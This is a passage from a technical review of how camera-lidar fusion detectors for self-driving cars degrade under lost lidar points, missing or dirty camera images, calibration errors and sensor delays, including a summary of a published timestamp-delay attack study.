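Training also seems to explain why results for BEVFusion with a 120° lidar view differ so much. Liang and colleagues reported 41.5 mAP for their BEVFusion, about twice TransFusion's 21.0 in the same comparison, but they describe fine-tuning detectors on the simulated faults, and their code page lists a separate trained model for each width of view. Park and colleagues, apparently using the standard model, measured only 21.1. A separate camera stream can let a detector recover objects in the lidar's blind area, but the detector seems to need training on the fault first.

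### Fewer points and fewer beams

Thinning the point cloud does much less harm than removing it. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, deleted random lidar points from the input of an unmodified MIT BEVFusion. They compared it with the lidar-only version of the same network:

| Points deleted | Lidar only, mAP | Camera and lidar, mAP | Difference |
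|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 68.5 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 | 16.0 |

The cameras become more valuable as the lidar gets worse. With 90% of the points gone, the fused detector scores 50.1, while the lidar-only version scores 34.1 and the camera-only version 35.6. But the same design scores only around 0 to 1 mAP when the last 10% of the points are removed. A few points on an object are presumably enough to mark its place on the grid, and the detector can then rely on image features for the remaining information.

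In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, with 90% of the lidar points deleted, the fused network detected an object that the lidar-only network missed. The lidar-only network detected it five annotated frames later, when the object was closer to the car. At two annotated frames per second, that is a delay of about 2.5 seconds, in which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres.

In Ge and colleagues' test, the accuracy of the MIT BEVFusion fell sharply between four lidar beams and one. Its NDS was 64.6 with 16 of the 32 beams left, 61.5 with 8, 58.3 with 4 and 33.1 with 1. The camera-only version has an NDS of 41.2, so somewhere between four beams and one, the vehicle would do better with the camera-only network.

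Losing whole beams is worse than losing the same share of points at random. Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, tested both faults on nuScenes:

| Detector | All 32 beams | 16 beams | 4 beams | 1 beam | Half the points, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (lidar only) | 39.7 | 28.6 | 15.6 | 0.6 | 36.4 |
| TransFusion | 59.0 | 42.4 | 27.1 | 2.2 | 53.8 |
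| BEVFusion (Liang), with PointPillars | 54.0 | 47.5 | 42.1 | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| FCOS3D (camera only) | 29.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

Randomly deleting half the lidar points lowers TransFusion's score by 9%, while deleting half the beams lowers it by 28%. Random deletion thins out every object evenly, but removing beams widens the gaps between scan lines, and a small or distant object can fall entirely within a gap. A test that deletes random points may therefore overstate how safe a detector would be with a partly broken lidar.

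With four lidar beams, TransFusion already scores below FCOS3D, a camera-only detector of modest accuracy. BEVFusion does much better, keeping 78% of its mAP, but Kårefjärds and colleagues tested the version with PointPillars as its lidar stream, which gains the most from cameras. The standard version has a stronger lidar stream and keeps 63% in Park and colleagues' test. Some of the PointPillars version's apparent robustness therefore comes from its weak lidar stream.

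Early and late fusion are no more robust. Kårefjärds and colleagues reduced KITTI's lidar input from 64 beams to four. The 3D score fell from 62.9 to 6.0 for MVX-Net, which uses early fusion, and from 69.0 to 8.0 for CLOCs, a late-fusion method that can only rescore boxes from its lidar detector. The lidar-only PointPillars still scored higher than both, at 15.2.

But the number of beams alone doesn't determine the result. *SB-BEVFusion* used the MultiCorrupt version of the test, in which the MIT BEVFusion scored an NDS of 63.4 with 16 beams, close to Ge and colleagues' 64.6. With four beams it scored only 30.5, compared with 58.3 in Ge and colleagues' test. The small change that *SB-BEVFusion* made to the network can hardly explain the four-beam gap. The two tests may keep different beams, and four beams aimed at the road ahead are more useful than four aimed at the ground beside the car.

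### Can images recover an object that the lidar misses?

TransFusion's mAP falls from 66.9 to 34.6 in Yu and colleagues' object-failure test, where each object has a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the images recovered almost none of the missing objects. If half the objects vanish and the detector finds none of them, its score should fall by about half, to 33.5. TransFusion scored only 1.1 points more. This comparison is only indicative because mAP is not additive. Missing objects limit recall, but the false boxes remain, so precision falls too, and a detector that recovered nothing could score below half its original score.

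CenterPoint is a better reference because it uses no images. It keeps half its score, 28.4 out of 56.8, while TransFusion keeps 52%, MVX-Net 56% and PointAugmenting 45%. By this comparison, too, the images contribute very little.

But the figure for TransFusion may belong to a different model. Liang and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the one by Yu and colleagues, report the same scores of 34.6 mAP and 53.6 NDS for the lidar-only TransFusion-L, and 38.1 and 55.4 for TransFusion with cameras. An exact match on both metrics is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the result is probably mislabelled in one of the two papers. If 38.1 is correct, the images recovered perhaps only a seventh of the accuracy lost with the missing points.

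Park and colleagues report far higher scores on this test for some detectors, with 65.2 for SparseFusion, 63.2 for the MIT BEVFusion and 60.8 for DeepInteraction. If these scores are right, the three detectors lose only 8 to 13% of their clean scores and use the images to recover most of the missing objects.

The detectors' design does not explain their object-failure scores well. The two BEVFusions share the same basic design and score within about 3 points of each other with four beams, with a 120° view and with no lidar, but they differ by 24 points on object failure (63.2 and 39.2). The detectors that score high on object failure also fail to use their cameras in the area outside a 120° lidar view, where they score 21 to 24. They may need some lidar data around an object to interpret the images, and the object-failure test leaves that data intact. But this would not explain the gap between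 the two BEVFusions, because it should help both.

Ge and colleagues' results make it more likely that the test was faulty. They raised the share of affected objects in steps to 100%. With all the points on every object supposedly removed, the MIT BEVFusion still had an NDS of 62.1, compared with 41.2 for its camera-only version. Many of the objects' points were probably still there. The empty patches in the scan might show where objects had been, but they could hardly add 21 points in a detector that never trained on such scans.

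One possible cause is the way nuScenes detectors load their data. They merge the points from ten successive lidar sweeps to get a denser cloud, as *SB-BEVFusion* describes. A script that deletes an object's points only from the latest sweep would leave roughly nine tenths of them in place, and Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that such a loss would barely affect accuracy. This explanation is a guess, but Park and colleagues ran each re-tested detector with its own published code, so the fault simulation could easily have differed between detectors.

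The published descriptions of the test also differ. Liang and colleagues write that each frame has a 50% chance of being affected, and that each object in an affected frame then has a 50% chance of losing its points. That would remove the points from a quarter of the objects, but their lidar-only CenterPoint keeps only 55% of its score, which fits a loss of about half. Their code page describes a file with one true-or-false value per lidar scan, so the actual test may have removed the points from every object in half the frames. The MIT BEVFusion keeps 92% of its score, which even the mildest version of the test would not explain unless its cameras recover most of the affected objects.

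The behaviour of MoME, Park and colleagues' own detector, also suggests that the object-failure test removed few points. MoME sends each object query to a camera, lidar or combined decoder. With a 120° lidar view, it sends 62% of the queries to the camera decoder. In the object-failure test it sends 10%, barely more than the 6% on clean data. This is weak evidence, because many queries land on background where nothing has changed.

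Differences in the test code therefore probably explain most of the gap. Running a lidar-only detector through the code that produced the high scores would show whether they do. If that detector also kept 90% of its score, the code must have left in lidar points that it was meant to remove. Park and colleagues do list CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, but with the same 28.4 mAP and 48.5 NDS that Yu and colleagues published, so those scores presumably come from the older test. Until someone runs this check, scores above 60 are not good evidence that cameras can recover objects the lidar misses.

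### Robust to camera loss, or hardly using the cameras?

Camera failures look much less serious than lidar failures, but the loss depends on the detector. With only the front camera left, TransFusion loses 2.5 points and scores 64.4 mAP, while PointAugmenting falls from 46.9 to 31.6 and MVX-Net from 61.0 to 17.5.

As with TransFusion's high retention ratio, a small loss may only mean that the detector hardly used its images. One way to check is to compare the loss with the accuracy gap between the full detector and a lidar-only version. A loss about equal to that gap means the detector is falling back on its lidar as it should, while a larger loss means the missing images are also disrupting the lidar half of the network.

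| Detector and fault | Clean mAP | Lidar-only mAP | Images' contribution | Loss under fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion, front camera left | 66.9 | 64.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TransFusion, no cameras | 67.3 | 64.9 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| BEVFusion (Liang), front camera left | 67.9 | 64.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| BEVFusion (Liang), no cameras | 67.9 | 64.9 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| BEVFusion (Liu), no cameras | 68.5 | 64.7 | 3.8 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
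| MVX-Net, front camera left | 61.0 | 35 to 40 | 21 to 26 | 43.5 |

The lidar-only score for MVX-Net is an estimate based on PointPillars, which Yu and colleagues used to build its lidar stream. PointPillars alone scored 35.1 in experiments by Liang and colleagues and 39.7 in experiments by Kårefjärds and colleagues. The other rows also combine figures from different papers, so a difference of half a point is not meaningful.

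With five cameras missing, TransFusion falls back to about its lidar-only accuracy, which is acceptable in a failure. MVX-Net relies heavily on its images, and with five of them missing it scores only about half of what its lidar stream could achieve alone.

Complete camera loss lowers accuracy more for every detector in the table. Images add 2 to 4 points to the scores of TransFusion and the two BEVFusions, but removing all of them lowers those scores by 6 to 12. The newer detectors do no better without cameras. Park and colleagues measured 60.4 for UniTR, 59.7 for SparseFusion and 53.9 for DeepInteraction, all below the 64.9 of TransFusion-L. DeepInteraction also scores below CenterPoint, a much older lidar-only detector that reaches 56.2 in the same comparison. By Yu and colleagues' surviving-sensor standard, these detectors therefore fail when either sensor is missing.

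Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion scores 65.1 with the front camera alone and 56.2 with no cameras. This 9-point gap probably comes from what each test feeds the network in place of the missing images. Losing the last camera can't explain it, because when Ge and colleagues blanked the MIT version's cameras one by one, its NDS fell gradually (70.8, 70.0, 69.4, 68.6, 68.2, 67.5), with a drop of only 0.7 points for the sixth camera. Published camera-drop results for the same detector vary for this reason too. The MIT BEVFusion scores 61.8 in Ge and colleagues' test, 58.8 in Park and colleagues' and 56.4 in *SB-BEVFusion*.

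### When is a bad image worse than none?

In Yu and colleagues' tests, MVX-Net scores 45.5 with muddy camera lenses and 32.7 with missing cameras. TransFusion and PointAugmenting also score higher with mud, and only DETR3D scores lower, by 0.2 points. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that mud does more harm than missing images, or its suggestion that networks handle a black image better than a dirty one. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because the missing-camera score averages a case with one camera gone and a case with five gone, while the mud test removes none.

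Park and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, with all the images either black or muddy. All five fusion detectors in their table above score higher with muddy images than with black ones, by 2.3 points for UniTR and up to 10.6 for DeepInteraction. A muddy image still shows some of the scene, so DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scores 14.3 mAP with muddy images, compared with 0 with black ones.

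Whether a bad image is worse than none also depends on what "none" means. A fusion network that receives a black image still computes features from it and mixes them with the lidar features. A lidar-only network leaves images out altogether. For the MIT BEVFusion, enough results exist to put both on one scale:

| Camera input | mAP | NDS | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.5 | 71.4 | Kumar and colleagues |
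| Blurred patches, as from a soiled lens | 65.7 | 70.0 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Mud | 64.8 | 69.4 | Park and colleagues |
| None (lidar-only network) | 64.7 | 69.3 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Partly covered by obstacles | – | 68.6 | Ge and colleagues |
| All six black | 61.8 | 67.5 | Ge and colleagues |
| All six random noise | – | 66.9 | Ge and colleagues |
| All six black | 58.8 | 66.1 | Park and colleagues |

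Dirt on the lenses removes most or all of the accuracy gained from the cameras, leaving the detector about as accurate as a lidar-only network. Black images and random noise make it less accurate than that. Noise is slightly worse than black images, perhaps because it produces features that look more like real ones.

Accuracy also depends on how many cameras fail. With three black images, the MIT BEVFusion has an NDS of 69.4, nearly the same as the lidar-only network's 69.3. With noise instead of black images, it falls below the lidar-only network at three cameras. So the remaining cameras are still worth using when one or two are dead, but with four or more dead, a lidar-only network would produce better boxes. The margins are small, and this threshold applies to one detector on one dataset.

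In *SB-BEVFusion*, BEVFusion's NDS falls to 34.5 under the strongest fog and 49.9 under the strongest motion blur, both below the 53.6 it scores with the cameras removed entirely. These scores can't show how much bad images alone reduce accuracy, because both faults in MultiCorrupt are meant to affect the lidar data too.

The best evidence on dark images comes from the real night scenes in nuScenes. Park and colleagues list 39.8 mAP at night for TransFusion and 37.5 for the lidar-only TransFusion-L, so the images still add 2.3 points, compared with 3.5 in rainy scenes. The low night scores don't directly measure the effect of darkness. TransFusion-L scores 64.0 in rain, and lighting can't explain its drop to 37.5 at night, because a lidar supplies its own light. The night scenes probably contain a different and harder mix of objects. They also come from city streets with lamps and headlights,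 where cameras still capture a good deal. Images from an unlit country road could be much closer to the black ones in the simulated tests.

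## What does a small calibration error do to fusion?

When a camera turns slightly on its mount, its image quality doesn't change, but a fusion detector that still uses the old calibration matches lidar points to the wrong parts of the image.

### From lidar point to pixel

The projection has two steps, which fit into one equation:

$$z\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix} = K\,(R\,p + t), \qquad K=\begin{bmatrix}f&0&c_x\\0&f&c_y\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

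Here $p$ is the point's position measured from the lidar. The extrinsic calibration, a rotation $R$ and a translation $t$, converts it to a position $(x, y, z)$ measured from the camera, where $z$ is the distance straight ahead. The camera matrix $K$ contains the focal length $f$ in pixels and the image centre $(c_x, c_y)$. The point lands on pixel $(u, v)$, whose horizontal position is $u = f x/z + c_x$.

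Suppose the camera has turned sideways by 1 degree (a yaw error) and the software still uses the old $R$. A point 50 metres straight ahead is then misplaced by $50 \tan 1° \approx 0.87$ metres. In the image it shifts by $f \tan 1°$, or about 22 pixels for a focal length of 1,266 pixels, roughly that of the nuScenes front camera. This shift is the same at any distance, but it grows to about 31 pixels at the left and right edges of the image. If the camera instead slips sideways by a distance $s$, a point at depth $z$ shifts by $f s/z$ pixels, so distant points shift less.

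| Distance | 1° yaw error | Same error in the image | 10 cm sideways slip in the image | Width of a 1.8 m car in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.17 m | 22 pixels | 13 pixels | 228 pixels |
| 25 m | 0.44 m | 22 pixels | 5 pixels | 91 pixels |
| 50 m | 0.87 m | 22 pixels | 3 pixels | 46 pixels |

Beyond about 6 metres, the 1-degree rotation error shifts lidar points further in the image than the 10-centimetre position error does. At 50 metres, a pedestrian is about 15 pixels wide, so the 22-pixel shift from the rotation puts all of the pedestrian's lidar points on the background.

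Kårefjärds and colleagues tested shifts and rotations separately, adding random noise on all three axes up to a set limit. With the fusion step from Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion, their detector scored 57.2 mAP when calibrated correctly. Shifts of up to 10 centimetres lowered the score to 56.2, and shifts of up to a metre lowered it to 49.2. Rotations of up to 1 degree lowered it to 54.5, and rotations of up to 3 degrees lowered it to 46.4. The larger rotations are more likely in practice, because a bent bracket could easily tilt a camera by 3 degrees, whereas a camera could hardly slip by a metre unnoticed.

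### Where the error enters each design

In point-by-point designs such as PointPainting and MVX-Net, a calibration error attaches the wrong image information to a lidar point. For example, a point on a pedestrian may get the features of the wall behind them. The error doesn't change the point's 3D position, so the network still receives the correct shape.

The MIT BEVFusion can make a much larger error because its camera stream also relies on lidar. *GraphBEV* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software projects lidar points into the images and passes their distances to the camera stream as a guide to depth. After a calibration error, a pixel on a pedestrian 20 metres away may receive the depth of a wall 35 metres away. The network may then place the pedestrian's image features 15 metres too far back on the grid, whereas a 1-degree rotation by itself would misplace them by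 only 0.35 metres. This dependence on lidar depth may also contribute to BEVFusion's collapse in a lidar drop.

Concatenation on the bird's-eye-view grid adds a further mismatch. Even with correct depths, a 1-degree error at 50 metres moves the camera features by nearly three squares, each 0.3 metres wide. Each square then combines camera and lidar features from two different places. The convolutional layers that follow can absorb a small shift, but only as far as their training prepared them to.

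Attention-based fusion tolerates calibration errors better. TransFusion projects a whole box into the image and searches the area around it. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, the circle around the projected box has a radius of about 24 pixels. If the box lands 22 pixels off, the mask still gives the pedestrian's true position 43% of the full weight (with $\sigma = 1$), so the network has a fair chance of finding the right features. CMT doesn't look up a particular pixel. It labels camera and lidar features with positional embeddings, vectors that encode where each feature lies in space, and attention matches them. TransFusion still needs a roughly correct projection, so Song, Yang and colleagues' statement that most attention-based designs avoid projection matrices is too strong in its case.

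### What the tests found

For nuScenes-R, Yu and colleagues gave each camera its own random rotation of up to 5 degrees and a shift of about a centimetre. TransFusion's mAP fell only from 66.9 to 66.5, while PointAugmenting's fell from 46.9 to 43.6 and MVX-Net's from 61.0 to 50.8. The camera-only DETR3D fell the most, from 34.9 to 24.2, although it has no lidar data to misalign. It needs the calibration to locate objects in an image relative to the car, so some of the harm is unrelated to fusion.

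TransFusion lost about a fifth of its small gain from cameras, while MVX-Net lost 40 to 50% of its much larger gain. By this measure TransFusion is still more tolerant, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw scores. A difference of 0.4 points is also small enough to be partly noise.

*GraphBEV* uses the misalignment test from nuScenes-C but doesn't translate its random noise into degrees, so the scores are comparable with one another but not with those from nuScenes-R. Song, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ContrastAlign*, a second project by much of the same team, report the same baselines:

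| Detector | Clean mAP | Misaligned mAP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion-L (lidar only) | 65.1 | unaffected | 0 |
| TransFusion | 67.3 | 66.4 | 0.9 |
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 68.5 | 60.8 | 7.7 |
| ContrastAlign | 70.3 | 68.1 | 2.2 |
| GraphBEV | 70.1 | 69.1 | 1.0 |

With misaligned cameras, BEVFusion scores 4.3 points below a detector that has no cameras, so the vehicle would be better off ignoring the images. But Kårefjärds and colleagues' network still beat its lidar-only counterpart, PointPillars, by almost 7 points under 3-degree noise, because a weak lidar stream gains so much from images.

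With misalignment, BEVFusion's score falls from 64.6 to 50.3 for trucks and from 78.5 to 64.9 for motorcycles, but only from 88.2 to 86.1 for pedestrians. Both papers by Song's team state that misalignment affects small objects most, which follows from the geometry but doesn't match these scores. Lidar alone already detects pedestrians well (86.6 for TransFusion-L), so the network may have learned to rely less on images for them. It may need images to tell trucks from buses and trailers.

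MultiCorrupt seems to contradict nuScenes-R, in which misalignment hardly affected TransFusion. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that rotations of 1 to 3 degrees left TransFusion with 68.5% of its NDS, less than BEVFusion (70.5%), SparseFusion (71%), DeepInteraction (73%) and CMT (81%).

The likely explanation is that MultiCorrupt moves the lidar. TransFusion's result corresponds to an NDS of about 48.5, far below the 70.1 that its lidar-only version reaches on clean data. TransFusion uses images so little that misplacing them is unlikely to cause such a large drop on its own. Beemelmanns and colleagues also list spatial misalignment among the disturbances of lidar data. If the points rotate while the annotations stay put, every box that the detector derives from the lidar is in the wrong place, however well it handles the images. A lidar can come loose in practice, but that is a different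 fault from misplaced images. TransFusion also scored lower than BEVFusion, which gives little support to the benchmark's explanation that BEVFusion is especially sensitive because it uses projection early.

### How GraphBEV realigns the features

GraphBEV is a modified version of the MIT BEVFusion with two additional modules. LocalAlign deals with wrong depths in the camera stream:

1. The software projects the lidar points into each image, which gives a sparse map of depths.
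2. For each projected point, it finds the eight nearest projected points and collects their depths as well. If a calibration error has put the wall's depth on the pedestrian, the pedestrian's real depth is probably among the neighbours.
3. Convolutional layers encode the point's own depth and the eight alternatives, and combine them with the image features. From this the network estimates a new depth distribution for each feature cell and places the image features on the grid accordingly.

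GlobalAlign deals with any remaining shift between the two sets of grid features. During training, the software fuses the clean lidar and camera features and keeps the result as a target. It then shifts the camera features at random, and a small network predicts an offset in each direction for every grid square. The module uses these offsets to resample the lidar features, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the clean target. On the road, the module applies the predicted offsets without adding a random shift.

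GraphBEV scores 69.1 under misalignment, 8.3 points above BEVFusion's 60.8. It leads by 1.6 points on clean data, so the other 6.7 points come from better tolerance of misalignment. Adding only LocalAlign to BEVFusion raises its misaligned score to 67.0, while adding only GlobalAlign raises it to 63.1. This suggests that BEVFusion's weakness comes mostly from the lidar depths in its camera stream and less from the concatenation. Together, the two modules add about 8 milliseconds to a running time of 133 milliseconds per frame.

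*GraphBEV* is inconsistent about its choice of eight neighbours. It lists 70.1 mAP for eight neighbours and 69.8 for twelve in a comparison it describes as using misaligned data, but 70.1 is its clean score, and its misaligned score elsewhere is 69.1. If 69.8 is a misaligned score, twelve neighbours would work better than eight.

ContrastAlign matches whole objects between the lidar and camera features. It finds candidate objects separately in each, and training makes the features of a matching pair similar and those of neighbouring objects different. It then pairs each lidar object with the most similar camera object nearby. ContrastAlign loses slightly more accuracy than GraphBEV under misalignment and adds about 21 milliseconds of processing time.

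*MambaFusion* also has a module that learns offsets between camera and lidar features, and it reports the size of the calibration errors tested. Rotations of 1 degree and shifts of 10 centimetres lower its NDS from 74.8 to 71.6 with the module and from 73.2 to 67.9 without it, so the module removes about 40% of the loss. A smaller error of 0.5 degrees and 5 centimetres still lowers NDS by 1.4 points with the module.

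Training on misaligned data may achieve much of the same effect. Kårefjärds and colleagues added a little noise in the last round of training, which raised their fusion step from 44.1 to 49.4 mAP under 3-degree errors and slightly improved its score on correctly calibrated data. Without the noise, it did worse at 3 degrees than Liang and colleagues' fusion step, so its advantage came from the training. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a network that detects objects and estimates the misalignment at the same time. Correcting the calibration with that estimate helped little, because a network trained on miscalibrated data already handled the errors.

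Calibration drift also affects the related task of 3D panoptic segmentation, which labels every lidar point by class and object. Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, reports that sensor failures and drift lower leading networks' scores by 5 to 16 points. Under rotation errors, a network that gives unreliable image features less weight scored 4.5 to 12.6 points higher than two competing networks.

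### Correcting the calibration instead

Online recalibration estimates the correct calibration from ordinary driving data, without the printed targets that workshops use. Unlike a network that tolerates the error, it also corrects the calibration for every other program that relies on it. A large correction could indicate that a mount is loose.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEVCALIB*, do this with one image and one lidar scan. Their network starts from a wrong calibration and uses it to place the camera features on a bird's-eye-view grid with the lidar features. From the mismatch it predicts the rotation and translation that would correct the starting guess. The remaining errors, starting from guesses up to 1.5 metres and 20 degrees off, were:

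| Dataset | Remaining shift | Remaining rotation | Resulting error at 50 m, from rotation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.4 cm | 0.08° | 0.07 m |
| nuScenes | 6.0 cm | 0.3° | 0.26 m |
| CalibDB, the team's own | 38 cm | 2.5° | 2.2 m |

The paper also lists a better nuScenes result of 4.3 centimetres and 0.13 degrees for guesses up to 0.5 metres and 5 degrees off. Those totals can't be right, because the same row gives an average error of 6.7 centimetres along one axis alone.

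The CalibDB result matters most for a vehicle because the camera's position relative to the lidar varies between recordings in that dataset, whereas KITTI and nuScenes keep it nearly constant. A network trained on a constant arrangement can partly memorise it. *MambaFusion* cites drift of 0.5 to 2 degrees in deployed vehicles, so a correction that is itself off by 2.5 degrees could make the calibration worse. BEVCALIB still beat the other publicly available tools on CalibDB, the best of which was off by 86 centimetres and 3.3 degrees.

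Yuan and colleagues didn't run a detector with their corrected calibration, so their results can't be compared directly with GraphBEV's. The error that remained after their correction on nuScenes is close to the milder error in *MambaFusion*'s test, 0.5 degrees and 5 centimetres, which lowered NDS by 2.4 without the alignment module and by 1.4 with it. Recalibration would therefore probably work best when it removes most of a large error and the detector can tolerate the rest.

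### Can recalibration keep up with vibration?

Yu and colleagues argue that online calibration cannot remove the misalignment caused by vibration, because the vibration happens all the time. *GraphBEV* repeats this as a fact, while *ContrastAlign* says only that such errors are hard to mitigate this way. None of the three tests the claim. Yuan and colleagues instead present continuous recalibration as a remedy for shaken sensors, but they don't test it on a vibrating car either.

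The claim is plausible for fast vibration. A method that averages over many seconds of driving would settle on the camera's mean position and miss each shake. BEVCALIB needs only one image and one scan, so it could in principle follow the movement frame by frame. But it would have to finish before the camera moved again, and the paper's main text gives no running time. Its error would also have to be smaller than the shaking, so a correction with an error of 0.3 degrees would not help a camera that shakes by 0.2 degrees.

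The argument doesn't apply to slow drift. A bracket that bent last week holds the camera at the same wrong angle in every frame, so software can average out much of the random error over thousands of frames. *MambaFusion* cites two works for its drift figures, one of which is a 2013 paper by Jesse Levinson and Sebastian Thrun on automatic online calibration of cameras and lasers. Errors of 1 to 5 degrees, as in nuScenes-R, also look more like a displaced mount than vibration, since a camera that shook that far would probably blur its images. Vibration is therefore a poor reason to give up on recalibration for the larger errors in these benchmarks, though it does justify building tolerant networks.

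## What does a delay between the sensors do?

A delay between the camera and lidar puts each object out of place by however far it moved relative to the vehicle during the delay. No single correction fits the whole scene, unlike with a calibration error, which rotates or shifts the camera's whole view in the same way. If both sensors are equally late, their data agree, but the detector still finds objects where they used to be.

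### How a vehicle pairs images with scans

Cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 images a second and lidars only 10 to 20 scans, so many images have no scan from exactly the same moment. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe how the software usually chooses which image goes with which scan:

1. The computers attached to the sensors synchronise their clocks over the vehicle's network, often to within a microsecond.
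2. Each computer labels its images or scans with a timestamp from its own clock.
3. The fusion computer keeps the latest messages from each sensor in a buffer, a short queue ordered by timestamp.
4. For an image with timestamp $t_C$, the software finds the scan with the closest timestamp $t_L$. It accepts the pair if $|t_C - t_L| \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance window, 0.1 seconds in the team's experiments.

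The procedure uses only the timestamps, not the image or the points. Fusion depends on the gap between the true capture times, $|u_C - u_L|$, which the timestamps give correctly only if the clocks are right. Suppose the lidar's clock is 0.3 seconds ahead. The software pairs each scan with an image taken 0.3 seconds later, even though their timestamps match perfectly. Even with correct clocks, the window allows pairs captured up to 0.1 seconds apart.

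Such delays happen on real vehicles. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) examined a 30-minute log from a Zoox robotaxi in busy traffic. Its cameras and lidars capture data in sync ten times a second, but processing and transmission sometimes left the detector with an image or scan that was one frame (0.1 seconds) old. The makers of nuScenes discarded badly synchronised scenes, so researchers using that dataset have to create delays by substituting older data.

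### How far does a car move in a tenth of a second?

Suppose a car ahead is approaching at a relative speed of 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A lidar scan that is 0.1 seconds old shows it 1.5 metres from its present position. If the detector draws its box there, it fails two of the four distance thresholds in nuScenes.

| Age of the scan | Displacement at 15 m/s | Thresholds that still accept the box |
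|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.75 m | 1, 2 and 4 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 2 and 4 m |
| 0.25 s | 3.75 m | 4 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | None |

The same displacement applies to a parked car if the vehicle itself is driving at 15 metres per second.

An old image would do less harm here, because the car stays in the same part of the image and looks only 5% larger as it approaches from 30 metres to 28.5, while an up-to-date lidar scan gives its correct distance. A car crossing the road at the same speed and distance is a harder case because it shifts by about 63 pixels in the nuScenes front camera, nearly three times the shift from a 1-degree calibration error.

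### Frozen frames

In the tests for *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, the roughly linear fall in accuracy appeared whether the frozen frames were scattered or consecutive. With half the frames frozen, the mAP scores on nuScenes-R were:

| Detector | Clean | Lidar frozen | Cameras frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.8 | 26.1 | – |
| DETR3D (camera only) | 34.9 | – | 17.3 |
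| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 35.2 | 48.3 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 33.4 | 65.9 |

With frozen lidar, TransFusion keeps half its score, so the frozen frames probably contributed only a little, though slightly more than the score alone suggests. Frozen frames also produce confident boxes in the wrong places, which lower the precision of the whole test. To keep half its score despite these boxes, TransFusion must have got some others right in the frozen frames, such as those around parked cars while the vehicle was standing still.

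When Beemelmanns and colleagues froze frames from both sensors in MultiCorrupt, the five fusion detectors kept between 74.2% (BEVFusion) and 78.8% (CMT) of their NDS. These losses look milder partly because they are measured in NDS rather than mAP. TransFusion kept 77.7% of its NDS in this test and 74% on nuScenes-R with frozen lidar. The narrow range across the five detectors suggests that fusion design matters less for frozen data than for other faults. When the lidar lost beams, the same detectors kept between 63% and 79%.

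### DejaVu: delay as an attack

Shahriar and colleagues study deliberate delays in a paper accepted for the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Their attack, DejaVu, leaves the images and lidar points unaltered and changes only when the sensors seem to have captured them. They assume that the attacker already has access to the vehicle's internal network and can disturb the shared clock, forge timestamps or replay old data.

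The team first simulated the result on recorded data, with delays of up to five frames. They tested MVX-Net on KITTI and the MIT version of BEVFusion on nuScenes. A lidar delay of one frame had these effects on average precision:

| Detector and class | No delay | Lidar one frame late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net, cars | 84.1 | 9.7 | 88.5% |
| MVX-Net, pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 | 61.0% |
| MVX-Net, cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 | 55.1% |
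| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 30.5 | 65.7% |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 | 35.1% |
| BEVFusion, motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 | 38.6% |

One frame on KITTI is only about 0.1 seconds, but KITTI's scoring is strict. A predicted car box must usually overlap the true box by 70%, and a four-metre box fails this after shifting about 0.7 metres lengthwise. For nuScenes, one frame probably means the half-second between annotated frames. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) delayed the lidar by 0.5 seconds for another fusion detector, CMT, which kept 35% of its mAP, close to the 34% that BEVFusion kept on cars. Longer delays barely lowered BEVFusion's score further, perhaps because most of the displaced boxes were already beyond the 4-metre threshold.

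Late images lowered detection scores much less than late lidar data did. A one-frame delay lowered BEVFusion's score on cars by 7.4%, and MVX-Net's score hardly changed even at five frames. However, MVX-Net lost 12.7 points on nuScenes-R when the cameras froze. KITTI has only a forward-facing view, where many cars move along the line of sight and so barely shift in the image.

The team also tested MMF-JDT, a network that tracks objects from frame to frame. Its multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA) falls when it misses objects, reports false ones or confuses their identities. A three-frame camera delay cut MOTA for cars by 73%, while lidar delays reduced it less. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking relies on the rich texture in images to recognise the same object again. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023) reports the opposite pattern for two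 other trackers, whose robustness scores fell by nearly 60% with a lidar delay of 0.3 seconds but by only 10 to 20% with the same camera delay.

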